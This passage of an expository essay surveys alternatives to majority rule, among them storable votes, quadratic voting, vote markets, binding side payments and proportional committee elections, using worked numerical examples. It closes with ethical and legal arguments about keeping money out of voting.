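He may lose that chance if Ann guesses what the others will do. She can then move one of her votes to A, which passes by 3 to 2, and her remaining vote is still enough for the playground. How people should spend their votes depends on what they expect others to do as well as on what they care about. For this reason, Casella and Macé present storable votes as an improvement on majority rule rather than as a perfect rule.

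In a large electorate, people generally do best to spend all their movable votes on the single decision they care about most. Casella and Andrew Gelman therefore suggest that voters keep an ordinary vote on every proposal and receive one bonus vote to use where they like. They prove that in a large enough electorate this gives a higher expected total value than majority rule, whatever the bonus vote's weight. The proof assumes that people's values are independent, that no proposal is expected to be more popular or more important than another, and that supporters and opponents care equally on average. Without such symmetry, the bonus vote could make outcomes worse.

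Storable votes can also help a minority that would otherwise lose every decision. It has nothing to offer in a vote trade, because its votes are never pivotal. But with storable votes, it can concentrate its votes on one decision and win if the majority spreads its votes more thinly.

### Rationing claims of importance

A limited supply of votes discourages exaggeration, because a person who treats every issue as vital has no votes left for the ones that are. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein developed this idea in 2007. Suppose a committee has 100 decisions to make, and each member is known to care strongly about a tenth of them on average. The committee can require each member to mark exactly ten decisions as important, then choose the option with the highest total reported value for each decision. A member who falsely marks one decision as important must leave out another that matters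 more to them.

Some members will actually care strongly about eight decisions or 13, so they will have to misstate a few preferences. As the number of decisions grows, these misstatements become a smaller share of the total, and in the limit the method is fully efficient without payments.

This requires the committee to know in advance how often each member has strong feelings and how strong those feelings are. Each member's values must also follow the same pattern from one decision to the next and be independent of everyone else's. Casella and Macé admire the result but do not consider it a practical voting method.

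### A budget with rising prices

In the original form of quadratic voting, people buy votes with money, but they can instead use artificial credits, with an equal budget for everyone. Suppose everyone has 100 credits to spend on several proposals, and casting v votes on one proposal uses v² credits. One vote uses 1 credit, two use 4, and ten use all 100.

Let xₖ be how much a voter cares about proposal k, and vₖ the number of votes they cast on it, which need not be whole. Assume that each additional vote raises the chance of getting one's way by the same amount, c, on every proposal. The voter then wants to make

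c × (v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + …)

as large as possible while keeping v₁² + v₂² + … at 100.

A small increase in vₖ brings a benefit of c × xₖ per vote and costs 2vₖ credits per vote. The benefit per credit is therefore c × xₖ / 2vₖ. If this were higher for one proposal than another, the voter could gain by moving credits to it. At the best allocation it must be equal for all of them, which means that votes are proportional to intensity:

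vₖ = 10 × xₖ / √(x₁² + x₂² + …)

A voter who values two proposals at 3 and 4 casts 6 votes on the first and 8 on the second, which uses 36 + 64 = 100 credits. Voters spread their votes because each additional vote on the same proposal takes more credits than the last. If every vote took one credit, the benefit per credit would not fall as the voter cast more votes, and the voter would spend the whole budget on the proposal worth 4.

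The voter's best split depends heavily on the assumption about c. If the voter thought that an extra vote on the proposal worth 3 was twice as likely to matter, because polls showed a close contest, they would cast about 8.3 votes on it and 5.5 on the one worth 4. Casella and Macé note that the effect of an extra vote is not constant in general, even in large electorates, although voters might ignore this. When they wrote in 2020, nobody had rigorously analysed strategic behaviour under this system.

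The budget also has to treat everyone's concerns as equally large overall. A voter whose values are 300 and 400 casts the same 6 and 8 votes as one whose values are 3 and 4. If Ann, Alex and Bob followed the formula, Bob would cast about 9.9 votes against A, while Alex would cast 8.9 for it and Ann 5.1. A would pass by about 14 votes to 10, although its total value is −8. Bob cares three times as much about A as Alex does, but he casts only slightly more votes on it because A accounts for most of what each of them cares about.

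With only one proposal, the formula gives everyone 10 votes however much they care, so the result is the same as in an ordinary majority vote. Storable votes have the same limitation, and a vote trader would have nothing to ask for in return. All these methods depend on people being able to give up influence over something they care about less.

People can still bargain with each other when they have a budget. Suppose two voters agree about two proposals, but each plans to spend 4 credits to cast 2 votes on a different one. If each instead casts 1 vote on both proposals, every proposal still gets 2 votes from the pair, but each person spends only 2 credits. Allies save credits by splitting their votes this way because each extra vote on a proposal takes more credits than the last. Casella and Macé point out that this is very similar to logrolling.

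### Four California propositions

In a study that Casella and Macé summarise, Casella and Sanchez tried both kinds of budget on real issues. They recruited about 600 California residents online and asked them about four propositions being prepared for the state's 2016 ballot. Participants divided 100 points among the propositions to show how important each was to them. One group then voted with four ordinary votes and a bonus vote.

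The other group used a simplified form of quadratic voting. Each person chose to have four votes with a weight of 1 each, three with a weight of 1.2, two with a weight of 1.5 or one with a weight of 2, and could cast at most one vote on any proposition. The squares of the weights add up to between 4 and 4.5 in every case, so the options roughly follow the quadratic rule.

Casella and Sanchez drew repeated samples from the answers to simulate 10,000 sets of elections for each method. The minority won at least one of the four propositions in 30 to 40 per cent of them. They measured the benefits on a scale where deciding at random scores 0 and always choosing the side with more importance points scores 100 per cent. Storable and quadratic votes scored between 80 and 99 per cent, depending on the details of the simulation. Majority rule scored between 72 and 95 per cent.

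Quadratic voting and the bonus vote both consistently beat majority rule, but majority rule left little room for improvement. Quadratic voting let minorities win more often and generally captured more of the possible gain. When there was little to gain, however, some of those wins were mistakes. The bonus vote was simpler and less likely to overturn a majority needlessly, but its performance varied more with how people used it.

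These scores also depend on the assumption that everyone's concerns add up to 100 points. A person whose home was at stake had the same 100 points as one who barely cared about any of the propositions. The survey therefore shows that budgets can identify which issues matter most *to each voter*, but not whether budgets protect people who have more at stake than others.

### Budgets in committee elections

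Budgets can also divide influence when a group elects several people at once. Suppose six voters choose a committee of three by listing the candidates they approve. Four approve Amy, Ben and Cal, and the other two approve Dee and Eve. If the three candidates with the most approvals win, the four voters fill every seat.

A common standard of fairness gives each group a claim in proportion to its size. With n voters and k seats, the quota for one seat is n/k, which is two voters here. A group can object to a committee if it is large enough to claim some number of seats and can name at most that many candidates who would give each member more approved representatives than the committee does. The core is the set of committees to which no group can object. The committee of Amy, Ben and Cal is not in the core, because the two voters who support Dee and Eve can claim a seat for Dee.

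The main open question in this field since 2017 had been whether such a committee always exists. Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, prove that it does, for any number of voters and seats and any set of approvals. Earlier results covered only special cases, such as committees of up to eight members, or proved weaker guarantees. The AI model GPT-6 Astra found the voting rule and the proof in a long session with the researchers, and the Lean proof checker has confirmed the theorem.

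The proof uses imaginary payments. Each voter has a budget of 1, pays some of it to winning candidates they approve, and keeps the rest in reserve. A committee is in the core if there are payments that meet three conditions:

- Nobody pays any winner more than they keep in reserve.
- No winner receives more than the quota.
- The supporters of any losing candidate have less than the quota in reserve between them.

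Amy, Ben and Dee pass this test. Each voter in the larger group can give 1/3 to Amy and 1/3 to Ben and keep 1/3, while each voter in the smaller group gives 1/2 to Dee and keeps 1/2. Amy and Ben then receive 4/3 each, and Dee receives 1. Cal's supporters together have 4/3 left, and Eve's have 1. All of these amounts are below the quota of 2.

To see why the conditions rule out objections, suppose a group proposes a different list of candidates. Its members pay the same as before to any current winners on the list, and they offer their whole reserve to every new candidate they approve. Each member approves more candidates on the list than on the current committee, and no reserve is smaller than any payment it replaces, so each member's payments and offers add up to at least 1. The group's total is therefore at least its number of voters. But no candidate can receive more than the quota, and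 the new ones receive less, so the group has fewer voters than it needs to claim that many seats.

Becker and colleagues also show that suitable payments always exist. Their rule considers payments that meet the first two conditions and chooses the committee whose voters can divide their budgets most evenly, as scored by a measure called harmonic entropy. If the supporters of a losing candidate had a full quota in reserve, replacing one of the winners with that candidate would raise the score, so the committee with the highest score must also meet the third condition. A computer can efficiently find a committee in the core by starting with any committee and making such replacements until none raises the score by enough.

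By contrast, the core is always empty in majority votes on how to divide a sum of money, because any majority can take everything. Here a group can claim only its share of the seats, so a majority cannot get its way by excluding everyone else.

The payments are only a way to check that the committee is fair. No voter receives anything, and the ballots do not record how strongly someone wants a candidate to win. The protection also depends on having several seats. If there is only one, the quota is the whole electorate, so a winner is outside the core only if nobody approves of that candidate and everybody approves of the same other candidate. An intense minority can therefore claim council seats in proportion to its size, but it has no such claim when the town elects a mayor.

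## What happens when votes can be bought

If proposal A is the only issue, Bob has only money to bargain with. Suppose the law lets people sell their votes, so that a buyer can cast every vote he has bought. Such a market might help Bob, since he would pay up to 30 to stop a proposal worth 22 to Ann and Alex together.

### Why no price works

In an ordinary market, the price settles where the number of units people want to sell equals the number people want to buy. Casella and colleagues use this three-person example to show that votes may have no such price. Bob needs only one extra vote, so he never wants two:

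- Above 30, Bob would rather lose than pay, but Ann and Alex would both like to sell.
- Between 12 and 30, Ann and Alex both want to sell, but Bob wants only one vote.
- Between 10 and 12, Alex will sell, but Ann would rather have A than the money. Once Bob has Alex's vote, however, Ann's vote can no longer save A, so she will sell it for anything she can get. There are again two sellers and one buyer.
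- Below 10, neither Ann nor Alex will sell Bob the vote he needs, but he still wants to buy one.

A market therefore cannot produce Bob's original bargain, in which he pays each of them 13, because he would be paying for a vote he doesn't need.

The problem remains when preferences are secret, although some economists thought it arose only because everyone knew which side each voter was on. If one person holds two of the three votes, the third is worthless whatever its owner wants.

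### Letting voters randomise

Casella and colleagues avoid the problem by letting people choose at random between buying and selling. Supply and demand then have to match only on average, and if they differ in any one case, chance determines which orders go through. In equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing their own plan, given the price and what the others are doing.

For Ann, Alex and Bob, the price of a vote is 6. Bob tries to buy one vote, Alex offers to sell one, and Ann tosses a coin to decide whether to buy or sell. If she offers to sell, she competes with Alex and has an even chance of getting 6 from Bob. If she tries to buy, she competes with Bob and has an even chance of getting Alex's vote, which would give her A for a net gain of 12 − 6 = 6. Both plans are worth 3 to her on average, so she is willing to choose between them by coin toss.

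Bob gets the extra vote three quarters of the time. The average payoffs are:

| Arrangement | Ann | Alex | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no trading | 12 | 10 | −30 | −8 |
| Market for votes, on average | 3 | 7 | −12 | −2 |
| B stays, Bob pays 13 to each | 13 | 13 | −26 | 0 |

The market raises the total by 6, but only Bob is better off than under majority rule. Ann and Alex would both prefer a ban on selling votes, although neither gains by refusing to sell while the market is open.

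If Bob loses 15 from A instead of 30, all three behave as before. A now has the higher total, 7, and would win every time under majority rule. With the market, A passes only a quarter of the time, and the average total is 1.75.

The general model has n voters, each equally likely to favour either option. Everyone except the two people who care most offers to sell. The person who cares most tries to buy (n − 1)/2 votes, just enough for a majority with their own, and the runner-up randomises between doing the same and selling. If the two care almost equally, both randomise. The price of a vote is usually the runner-up's value divided by n + 1. With nine voters and a runner-up who values winning at 500, a vote costs 50, and the four votes needed for complete control cost 200.

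Whenever anyone trades in this equilibrium, one person ends up with a majority of the votes. Casella and colleagues compare the market to an auction for the right to be dictator.

In a small group, a dictator who cares far more than everyone else may be better than majority rule, but this becomes less likely as the group grows. With 101 voters, majority rule gives each person about a 54 per cent chance of getting the result they want. In the market, the dictator is certain to get it and everyone else has a 50 per cent chance, so the average is about 50.5 per cent. The market does better only if the dictator's stronger feelings outweigh this lower average. With 501 voters, the dictator must care at least about 20 times as much as the average voter.

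Casella and colleagues prove that in any sufficiently large group, majority rule yields a higher expected total value than letting people buy and sell votes. If each person's value is equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum, majority rule does better in groups of every size.

An experiment tested the theory on 56 students at the California Institute of Technology, in groups of five or nine. Each student learned privately which option would earn them money and how much, and had two minutes to trade votes before the group voted. Vote prices started too high and fell as the students gained experience. In six of the eight markets, the estimated long-run price was consistent with the theory once the theory allowed for people's dislike of risk.

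In groups of five, one of the two students with the most at stake gained a majority of the votes in 62.5 per cent of rounds, and in 80 per cent of rounds in the last part of the session. In groups of nine, the figures were only 10 and 20 per cent, perhaps because two minutes was too short to buy four votes.

With fewer dictators than predicted, the students often did better than the theory implied. Even so, trading beat majority rule by a statistically significant margin in only one of the eight markets, and did significantly worse in all four where the stakes were spread more evenly.

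### When the minority is known

In most real disputes, people know which side is larger. Casella and Turban (2014), in *Democracy Undone*, find that an equilibrium with randomising voters usually exists in this case too. The person who cares most on each side tries to buy enough votes for a majority, and everyone else offers to sell. The buyer from the larger side must buy votes even from allies, who might otherwise sell them to the opponent.

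The majority then gains no advantage from its size, because the result depends on which of the two buyers succeeds. The minority always wins more often than it would if the side with the higher total value won every time. As the electorate grows, the minority's chance of winning approaches one half, however small the minority is.

Suppose 90 per cent of a large electorate want a bypass, and supporters and opponents care equally on average. The winners hold 90 per cent of the value at stake under majority rule, but only about 50 per cent on average when votes can be bought. Casella and Turban prove that a vote market always does worse than majority rule in large electorates, and that the loss is greater when the minority is smaller.

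But their model draws everyone's intensity from the same distribution, so in a large electorate the majority almost always has the higher total value too. The proof therefore does not cover cases where a large minority is known to care much more than the majority, which is when a remedy for majority rule is most needed.

### Bargaining between leaders

A person who sells a vote ignores the harm to allies, but a party leader who bargains for the whole group can take it into account. Casella, Palfrey and Turban (2014), in *Vote Trading With and Without Party Leaders*, compared the two arrangements in an experiment with 197 students at New York University and Caltech.

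In the market sessions, three students on one side and two on the other traded votes freely. In the leader sessions, one student represented each side, and the two leaders held either three votes and two votes or one vote each. The computer drew each student's value for winning from 1 to 100. A leader had a single value for the whole side, so when the votes were split three to two, the minority leader was as likely as the majority leader to value winning more.

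The theory predicted these results, with total payoffs given as a percentage of the highest possible:

| Arrangement | Minority wins if the higher total always wins | Minority wins with trading | Payoff without trading | Payoff with trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market, three against two | 22.5% | 52.5% | 95% | 84.2% |
| Leaders, three votes against two | 50% | 25% | 75% | 94% |
| Leaders, one vote each | No minority | No minority | 75% | 100% |

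The majority leader is like the owner of a house that the minority leader may want to buy. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when neither side knows the other's value, and either value could be higher, no bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the house more than the seller does. Their proof assumes that both sides are free to walk away, that neither has a reason to lie about how much they value the house, and that no outsider subsidises the deal.

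Suppose one leader bargains for Ann and Alex, who together value A at 22. Bob doesn't know this and thinks their value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40. If he offers b for the decision, the leader accepts with probability b/40, and Bob gains 30 − b. His expected gain is

(30 − b) × b/40

which is highest at b = 15. The leader refuses, and A passes. An offer of 25 would have made everyone better off, but Bob would then have overpaid in all the cases where 15 was enough.

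By the same reasoning, the minority leader in the experiment should offer half of what the decision is worth to them, so the two leaders trade only if the minority leader values it at least twice as much as the majority leader does. They make no bad trades, but they miss half of the worthwhile ones. Even the best possible procedure would raise the predicted payoff only from 94 to 96 per cent.

When each leader has one vote, a coin toss decides the result unless they trade, so each in effect owns half the decision. The theorem does not apply to this case. In the auction used in the experiment, the leader who cares more should always bid more and win.

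The results closely matched the theory for unequal groups. In the later rounds of every session, leaders earned more than they would have without trading, and students in the open market earned less. When the minority leader cared more than the majority leader, the minority leader bought the decision 57 per cent of the time, compared with a predicted 50 per cent. Only 4 of 91 such purchases lowered the total. The leaders with one vote each did worse than predicted. They traded 79 per cent of the time, and the leader who cared more was the buyer in 84 per cent of those trades.

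These leaders had an easier job than real party leaders because each had only their own payoff to consider. A real party leader has to find out what the members want and may also have personal interests.

### A floor manager and shared power

In a model by Philipson and Snyder (1996), which Casella and Macé describe, a floor manager sets the price of votes and arranges all the trades. Everyone knows who belongs to the minority. The manager buys votes on the minority's behalf only if every member of the majority offers to sell, and then divides the money equally among the majority members.

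This arrangement can produce Bob's original bargain. Ann needs at least 12 to give up A, and Alex must get the same amount as Ann, so Bob has to pay at least 24. He would pay up to 30. Everyone gains, because Ann and Alex can each block a deal they dislike.

The equal payments also prevent some worthwhile deals. If A cost Bob 23, keeping B would still give the higher total, but he would not pay 24 for it. This rule becomes more expensive as the majority grows, because every member must receive as much as the one who needs the most. The manager also has to control the whole market, since Bob would otherwise buy one vote privately.

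Without a manager, trading can take odd forms. Casella and Macé describe a model by Iaryczower and Oliveros (2016) in which three legislators meet in pairs to buy and sell votes. One legislator may act as a middleman, buying a vote and reselling it to another at a loss, because the resale helps bring about a policy the middleman wants.

Another solution is to change how votes determine the outcome. In Xefteris and Ziros's model of power-sharing, each side's influence on the outcome is proportional to its share of the votes. If 60 per cent of the votes favour spending a grant on a park and 40 per cent favour a library, the group might divide the money in the same proportions. Every extra vote then has some effect, instead of one vote deciding the outcome and the rest being worthless.

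If preferences are private and everyone's values come from the same distribution, nobody in this model expects to lose when the market opens, because a trade between other people is as likely to help any given person as to harm them. If everyone knows everyone's preferences, some people may expect to lose. Only the person with the strongest preference on each side buys votes, and the group may do worse than without trading.

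A laboratory test by Tsakas and colleagues (2020) found gains under power-sharing and losses under majority rule, as the theory predicted. But some participants lost even under power-sharing. Power-sharing also cannot be used for a choice that the group cannot divide, such as whether to approve a merger.

### Paying the square of the votes

People can pay for quadratic votes with money instead of credits. In *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl (2015) propose that a voter who buys *n* votes pay the election organiser *n*² dollars, and that the organiser then divide the proceeds among the voters.

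In one example, a town is deciding whether to build a park that is worth $100 to each of 10,000 people and −$2 to each of another 11,000. A majority would vote against it, although its total value is $978,000.

To see how quadratic voting changes the result, let x be the amount a voter would pay to get their way. Let p be the increase in their chance of winning from each vote, and v the number of votes they buy, which need not be whole. The voter chooses v to maximise

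pvx − v²

A small increase in v brings a benefit of px per vote and costs 2v per vote. The voter buys until the two are equal, which gives

v = px/2

If p is the same for everyone, votes are proportional to intensity. Each supporter of the park buys 50 times as many votes as each opponent. Together, the supporters cast as many votes as 500,000 opponents would, so they easily defeat the 11,000 actual opponents.

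If every vote cost the same, the people who cared most would keep buying as long as p stayed the same, and control would become concentrated, as in an ordinary vote market. If the total cost rose with the cube of the number of votes, px would equal 3v², and votes would be proportional to the square root of intensity, so a park supporter would buy only about seven times as many votes as an opponent. Higher powers would bring the result closer to one person, one vote.

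The derivation depends on p being constant. Goeree and Zhang (2017) show that p is approximately constant in a large electorate whose values follow a normal distribution centred on zero. The combined votes of everyone else follow a wide bell curve, and one person's votes cover such a small part of it that the curve is nearly flat there. Lalley and Weyl (2019) extend the result to many other distributions. Some people with extreme preferences do not follow the formula, but they are too rare to change the conclusion.

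Quadratic voting is not guaranteed to be efficient in a small group. Casella and Macé report that it generally still does better than majority rule, and that the losses are limited when it does worse.

In a large electorate, the payments can be tiny. If each vote raises the chance of winning by 0.001, a park supporter buys 0.05 votes and pays a quarter of a cent. At that price, people might buy votes for reasons largely unrelated to changing the result. The organiser could lower the price so that people buy more votes, but some would then spend large sums.

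As with credits, allies pay less if they split their purchases. A person's willingness to pay also depends partly on wealth, as it does whenever votes are bought with money.

Goeree and Zhang tested the method in a laboratory, with each person receiving the average of what the others paid. Casella and Macé report that it produced significantly higher payoffs than majority rule. People with moderate preferences gained most because they received much of the money that others spent. They also bought more votes than the theory predicted, while people with extreme preferences bought fewer. After trying both methods, 90 per cent of the groups chose vote buying over majority rule. This is good evidence that people can learn to use the method. However, the experimenters assigned the stakes, so participants did not have to work out what a public decision was worth to them.

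### Buyers from outside the group

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2007) shows that a lobbyist who has no vote can sometimes buy a decision for almost nothing by making payments depend on whether a vote is pivotal.

Suppose A costs Bob only 15, so A has a total value of 7. A company would gain 1 if the group kept B. It tells Ann and Alex separately, "If you vote against A, I will pay you 13 if your vote decides the result and a penny if it doesn't."

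If Ann expects Alex to vote for A, her own vote is decisive, and she prefers 13 to the 12 she would get from A. If she expects Alex to vote against A, then A will fail whatever she does, and voting against it earns her the penny. Voting against A is therefore best for her in both cases, and the same is true for Alex. A fails by 3 to 0, so no single vote is decisive, and the company pays two pennies. It gains almost 1, while Ann, Alex and Bob lose 7 in total.

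A binding agreement between Ann and Alex to vote for A would defeat the scheme, as would a secret ballot. The voters must also believe the offer, so the company needs to show that it could pay 13 even though it expects not to.

### Paying for the outcome

Instead of buying Ann's and Alex's votes, Bob could promise them money if B stays. He would then have no surplus vote to resell, but such promises may still fail to produce an efficient result. Lazrak and Zhang cite a 2005 paper by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie, which shows that inefficiency can persist when people make promises before a game, especially if they do not coordinate.

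Lazrak and Zhang give a simple example of how a reform can fail even when its supporters could buy the opponent's vote. The reform is worth −4, 2 and 3 to three people, who must all approve it. The total is 1, so the two supporters could afford to compensate the opponent. But neither would pay 4 alone, because the reform is worth less than that to each. If each expects the other to promise nothing, neither has a reason to promise anything, and the reform fails. If they act together, they can promise the opponent 1 and 3, and it passes.

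In Lazrak and Zhang's main model, people can coordinate in this way, and their binding promises always lead to the option with the higher total value, as Bob's did. Lazrak and Zhang also give an exact test of whether a set of promises is stable. In every group with enough votes to overturn the decision, the members' gains and losses from it, including all promised payments, must add up to zero or more.

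Under majority rule, this test does not require Bob to compensate Ann and Alex separately. He must pay them 22 in total, but he could promise 4 to Ann and 18 to Alex. Ann would rather have A, which is worth 12 to her, so she would pay up to 8 to change the result. Alex values A at 10, so he and Bob would each lose 8 by switching to A and would need more than that to agree. Ann therefore cannot win over either of them. The deal is stable and has the highest total, but it leaves her 8 worse off than a vote without payments. If keeping B required unanimous consent, Bob would have to promise her at least 12.

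Some of the money may go to people who already support the winning side. Suppose a reform needs three votes out of four and is worth −5, 1, 2 and 10 to the members. It has the votes to pass, but the opponent could pay the weakest supporter slightly more than 1 to switch sides. The strongest supporter can prevent this by promising 3 to the opponent and 1 to the weakest supporter if the reform passes.

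Lazrak and Zhang see a similar pattern in the United States Senate, where the moderate Democrat Joe Manchin greatly influenced the contents of his own party's Inflation Reduction Act. The comparison is suggestive, but a senator who wins changes to a bill may just want a better bill.

Promises of payment can also affect whom voters choose to represent them. *Do Side Payments Help?* (Bård Harstad, 2008) studies voters who appoint delegates to bargain for them. Reluctant delegates can demand more compensation, so voters may choose delegates who like a project less than they do.

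Suppose two regions must both approve a railway, worth 10 to the north and 4 to the south, and their delegates always split the gains equally. If the delegates share their voters' views, the total gain is 14, so the north pays the south 3 and each region gets 7. But if southern voters send a delegate who values the railway at −4, the delegates see a total gain of only 6. An equal split gives each delegate 3, so the north pays 7, and southern voters get 4 + 7 = 11.

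Northern voters can respond by choosing a delegate who values the railway at only 2. The delegates' combined value is then 2 − 4 = −2, so they reject a railway that voters in both regions want. If payments were impossible, neither region would gain from sending a reluctant delegate, and both would approve the railway. But if southern voters themselves valued the railway at −4, it could not go ahead without a payment from the north.

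## The case for keeping money out of voting

Bob would commit a crime in almost any public election if he paid Ann and Alex 13 each for their votes, even though all three would gain. Hasen (2000) points out in *Vote Buying* that buying votes in political elections is illegal in every American state and in federal elections. He examines three reasons for the ban, which he calls equality, efficiency and inalienability, and finds that each rests on debatable assumptions about voting and the political system.

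An open market for votes usually lowers the total value in large groups, so efficiency is a good reason to forbid one. Efficiency is a weaker reason to forbid quadratic voting or binding promises, because they can raise the total, and the case for keeping them out of elections needs another argument.

### Rich and poor voters

The most familiar objection to using money in voting is that rich people would have more say. Quadratic voting does not remove this problem, and *Implementation by vote-buying mechanisms* (Eguia and Xefteris) shows how wealth affects the result.

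Suppose a voter with wealth wᵢ has well-being f(wᵢ), plus xᵢ if the voter's side wins. The term xᵢ measures how much the result matters to the voter, not how much the voter would pay for it. The marginal utility of wealth, f′(wᵢ), is the well-being gained from one more dollar, and it is lower for richer people.

A small payment of v² dollars for v votes lowers the voter's well-being by about f′(wᵢ) × v². If each vote raises the chance of winning by p, the voter chooses v to maximise

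p × xᵢ × v − f′(wᵢ) × v²

By the same reasoning as before, this gives

v = (p/2) × xᵢ / f′(wᵢ)

Votes are therefore proportional to how much people care *divided by* how much a dollar matters to them.

Eguia and Xefteris illustrate this with household incomes of $28,000 and $142,000, the 20th and 80th percentiles in the United States in 2019. They assume f is the logarithm of wealth, so a dollar matters half as much to someone who is twice as rich. If two people with these incomes care equally about a vote, the richer one buys about five times as many votes. If the poorer one cares three times as much, the richer one still buys about 1.7 times as many.

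This happens even when the payments are tiny and nobody runs out of money. The richer voter buys more because each dollar is less of a sacrifice. If taking part also has a fixed cost, such as an hour off work, the bias gets worse, because in a large electorate only the people willing to pay the most will vote.

A steeper price reduces the advantage of wealth. If the cost rises with the fourth power of the number of votes, the richer person in the example has only 1.7 times the influence when both care equally. But a steeper price also reduces the influence of people who care more. In another of Eguia and Xefteris's examples, a quarter of the voters would each pay ten times as much to win as each of the others would. They win if the cost rises with the square or cube of the number of votes, but lose if it rises with the fourth power. They might pay more because they care more or just because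 they are richer, so no exponent can favour only the voters who care more.

If rich and poor people have the same mix of opinions, each group would reach the same decision on its own, so giving one group more weight doesn't change the result. It can change the result when their opinions differ. Suppose a town has 20 rich residents and 80 poor ones, and must decide whether to turn a marina into a public beach. Each rich resident would lose 1 unit of well-being, each poor resident would gain g, and the rich have five times as much influence per unit of well-being.

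| Gain to each poor resident, g | Choice with higher total well-being | Majority vote | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Marina | Beach | Marina |
| Between 0.25 and 1.25 | Beach | Beach | Marina |
| Above 1.25 | Beach | Beach | Beach |

Majority rule and quadratic voting can both choose the side that cares less in total. Majority rule does this when a poor majority barely cares about the outcome but outvotes a rich minority that cares much more. Quadratic voting does it when the poor care more in total but cannot outspend the rich.

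### Taking wealth out of the price

One alternative to using money in voting is to give everyone the same budget of artificial credits. In 2019 the Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used a quadratic method with tokens to help choose how to spend about $40 million. Equal budgets remove the effect of wealth, but they also treat everyone's concerns as equally large overall.

Another option is to charge richer people more. Eguia and Xefteris note that dividing each person's price by f′(wᵢ) would, in theory, make votes depend only on how much people care. With their logarithmic formula, a vote that costs the poorer household $1 would cost the richer one about $5. The organiser would have to know everyone's wealth and judge how much a dollar matters to each person, which is partly a moral question. The blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians suggests a simpler approach, which is to limit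 how much anyone can spend on votes or how many they can buy, like the limits many democratic theorists want on campaign spending.

A more ambitious reply is to equalize wealth first and sell votes afterwards. A dollar would then matter equally to everyone, provided they had the same needs. But quadratic voting is a poor way to decide on the redistribution. Consider a proposal to take $100 from one rich resident and give $1 to each of 100 others. The rich resident would pay up to $100 to stop it, and the others together would pay up to $100 to pass it, so the two sides would buy the same number of votes, whereas a majority vote would pass the proposal by 100 to 1.

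Posner and Weyl, who founded a company to commercialise quadratic voting, argue that it would produce fairer results than politics does now, partly because people could buy votes openly instead of spending money on less visible kinds of influence. They think the taboo on buying votes reflects the harm that money does under ordinary majority rule, and that its logic does not apply to quadratic voting.

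Comparing vote buying with existing political spending is reasonable, since one person, one vote does not stop rich people from hiring lobbyists. But the comparison holds only if vote purchases replace other political spending, and a rich person could do both. An advertisement that persuades a thousand people also changes how those people use the votes they buy.

Some critics would object to unequal influence even if the right side won. Voters who cast few votes because they have little interest in the issue have chosen to leave the decision to others, but voters who can't afford more votes haven't made that choice. Giving everyone an equal budget of credits would meet this objection. Discounts for the poor would meet it only if they were large enough to give everyone a similar opportunity.

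### The people outside the deal

In *Vote markets, democracy and relational egalitarianism*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2022) imagines three campers who can make either fishing rods or bows and arrows. Two of them, Seller and Upright, prefer fishing rods. The third, Buyer, pays Seller a small sum to vote for bows, and bows win. Upright gets neither the fishing rods nor the money. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks Upright has no obligation to accept the result.

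A better explanation for Upright's complaint is that Seller could ignore how the sale affected him. The complaint cannot be only that Upright lost, because Buyer would have lost an ordinary vote.

Vote buying becomes a bigger problem as the number of sellers grows. Suppose nine households vote on whether one of them may open a quarry, which would be worth 20 to its owner and cost each of the other eight 10. The owner needs four more votes. If each neighbour thinks their own vote has a 1 in 20 chance of deciding the result, selling it costs them 0.5 on average, so they will accept 1. The owner spends 4 to gain 20, and the quarry costs the neighbours 80. Even a neighbour who knew their vote was decisive would have no selfish reason to consider the 70 the other seven would lose.

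Marginal Revolution's *My thoughts on quadratic voting and politics as education* (2015) credits quadratic pricing with solving a problem in vote buying. No single seller considers what happens as a buyer approaches a majority, but a rising price makes the buyer consider it. The post still expresses doubt that formal efficiency is a broad enough standard for judging political processes.

However, quadratic pricing does not compensate the people who lose. The organiser can share out the proceeds, but an equal refund gives the same amount to someone who lives beside the quarry and someone who never hears it.

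Requiring everyone's consent would protect all eight neighbours. Each would demand at least 10, so an owner who gained only 20 would give up. If the quarry were worth 100, the owner could pay each neighbour 10 and keep 20. But if all eight held out for 13, their demands would total 104, more than the owner would gain, and a quarry that could have benefited everyone would never open. A neighbour who lost nothing from the quarry could also demand money for agreeing.

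A court could instead set compensation at each household's estimated loss, as courts do when a government takes land for a road. This prevents holdouts, but people must accept someone else's estimate of their loss.

### Whether a vote belongs to the voter

Another objection is that voters hold their votes in trust for the whole community. A trustee can decide how to invest a child's savings but may not sell that power. Lippert-Rasmussen, citing John Stuart Mill among others, describes a similar argument that voters have a duty to support the candidate they believe will promote the common good, and that a market would lead more of them to vote for other reasons.

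An obvious objection to keeping money out of voting is that people already vote for their own benefit, and politicians encourage them to. In *What makes vote buying wrong*, Jacoby mentions promises to give people $25,000 towards their first home, cut taxes on tips and cancel student debt. These promises are legal, yet a candidate who hands a voter a few dollars can go to prison. Brooks, in *Vote Buying and Tax-Cut Promises*, argues that promising tax cuts is also a form of vote buying. He considers both practices wrong, and says the difference is that only a ban on direct payments can be enforced.

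Campaign promises also differ from vote buying in how the voter benefits. A home buyer gets a promised subsidy if the candidate wins, whether or not she voted for that candidate, so her vote helps her only if it helps the candidate win. Someone who sells a vote is paid even if the vote helps bring about a result they dislike. In a model by Dekel et al. (2004), voters' preferences matter when parties compete with promises, but often hardly matter when parties pay voters in advance.

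Lippert-Rasmussen bases his own objection on this difference. Seller still thinks the campers should make fishing rods, but he would rather be paid to vote for bows than vote for rods unpaid. His vote therefore does not express a view on the question the three had agreed to settle. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people who disagree about a collective decision should treat one another as equals who each have a view on the question being decided. Selfish voters can meet this standard, as long as they vote for the result they want. Seller does not, even if all three campers are equally rich.

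The argument may also count against trading votes for votes. When Bob agreed to vote for the playground in return for Ann's vote against proposal A, he too voted for something he did not want. Anyone who accepts such trades among legislators needs to explain why Seller's trade is worse.

The objection is also compatible with compensation. Ann, Alex and Bob could vote between A without payments and the status quo with Bob paying Ann and Alex 13 each. Each could then vote for the package they preferred, and Ann and Alex would know about each other's payment. Lippert-Rasmussen acknowledges that the campers could have included the payment in their collective decision. His objection is therefore much stronger against a private sale than against a public offer to compensate the losers.

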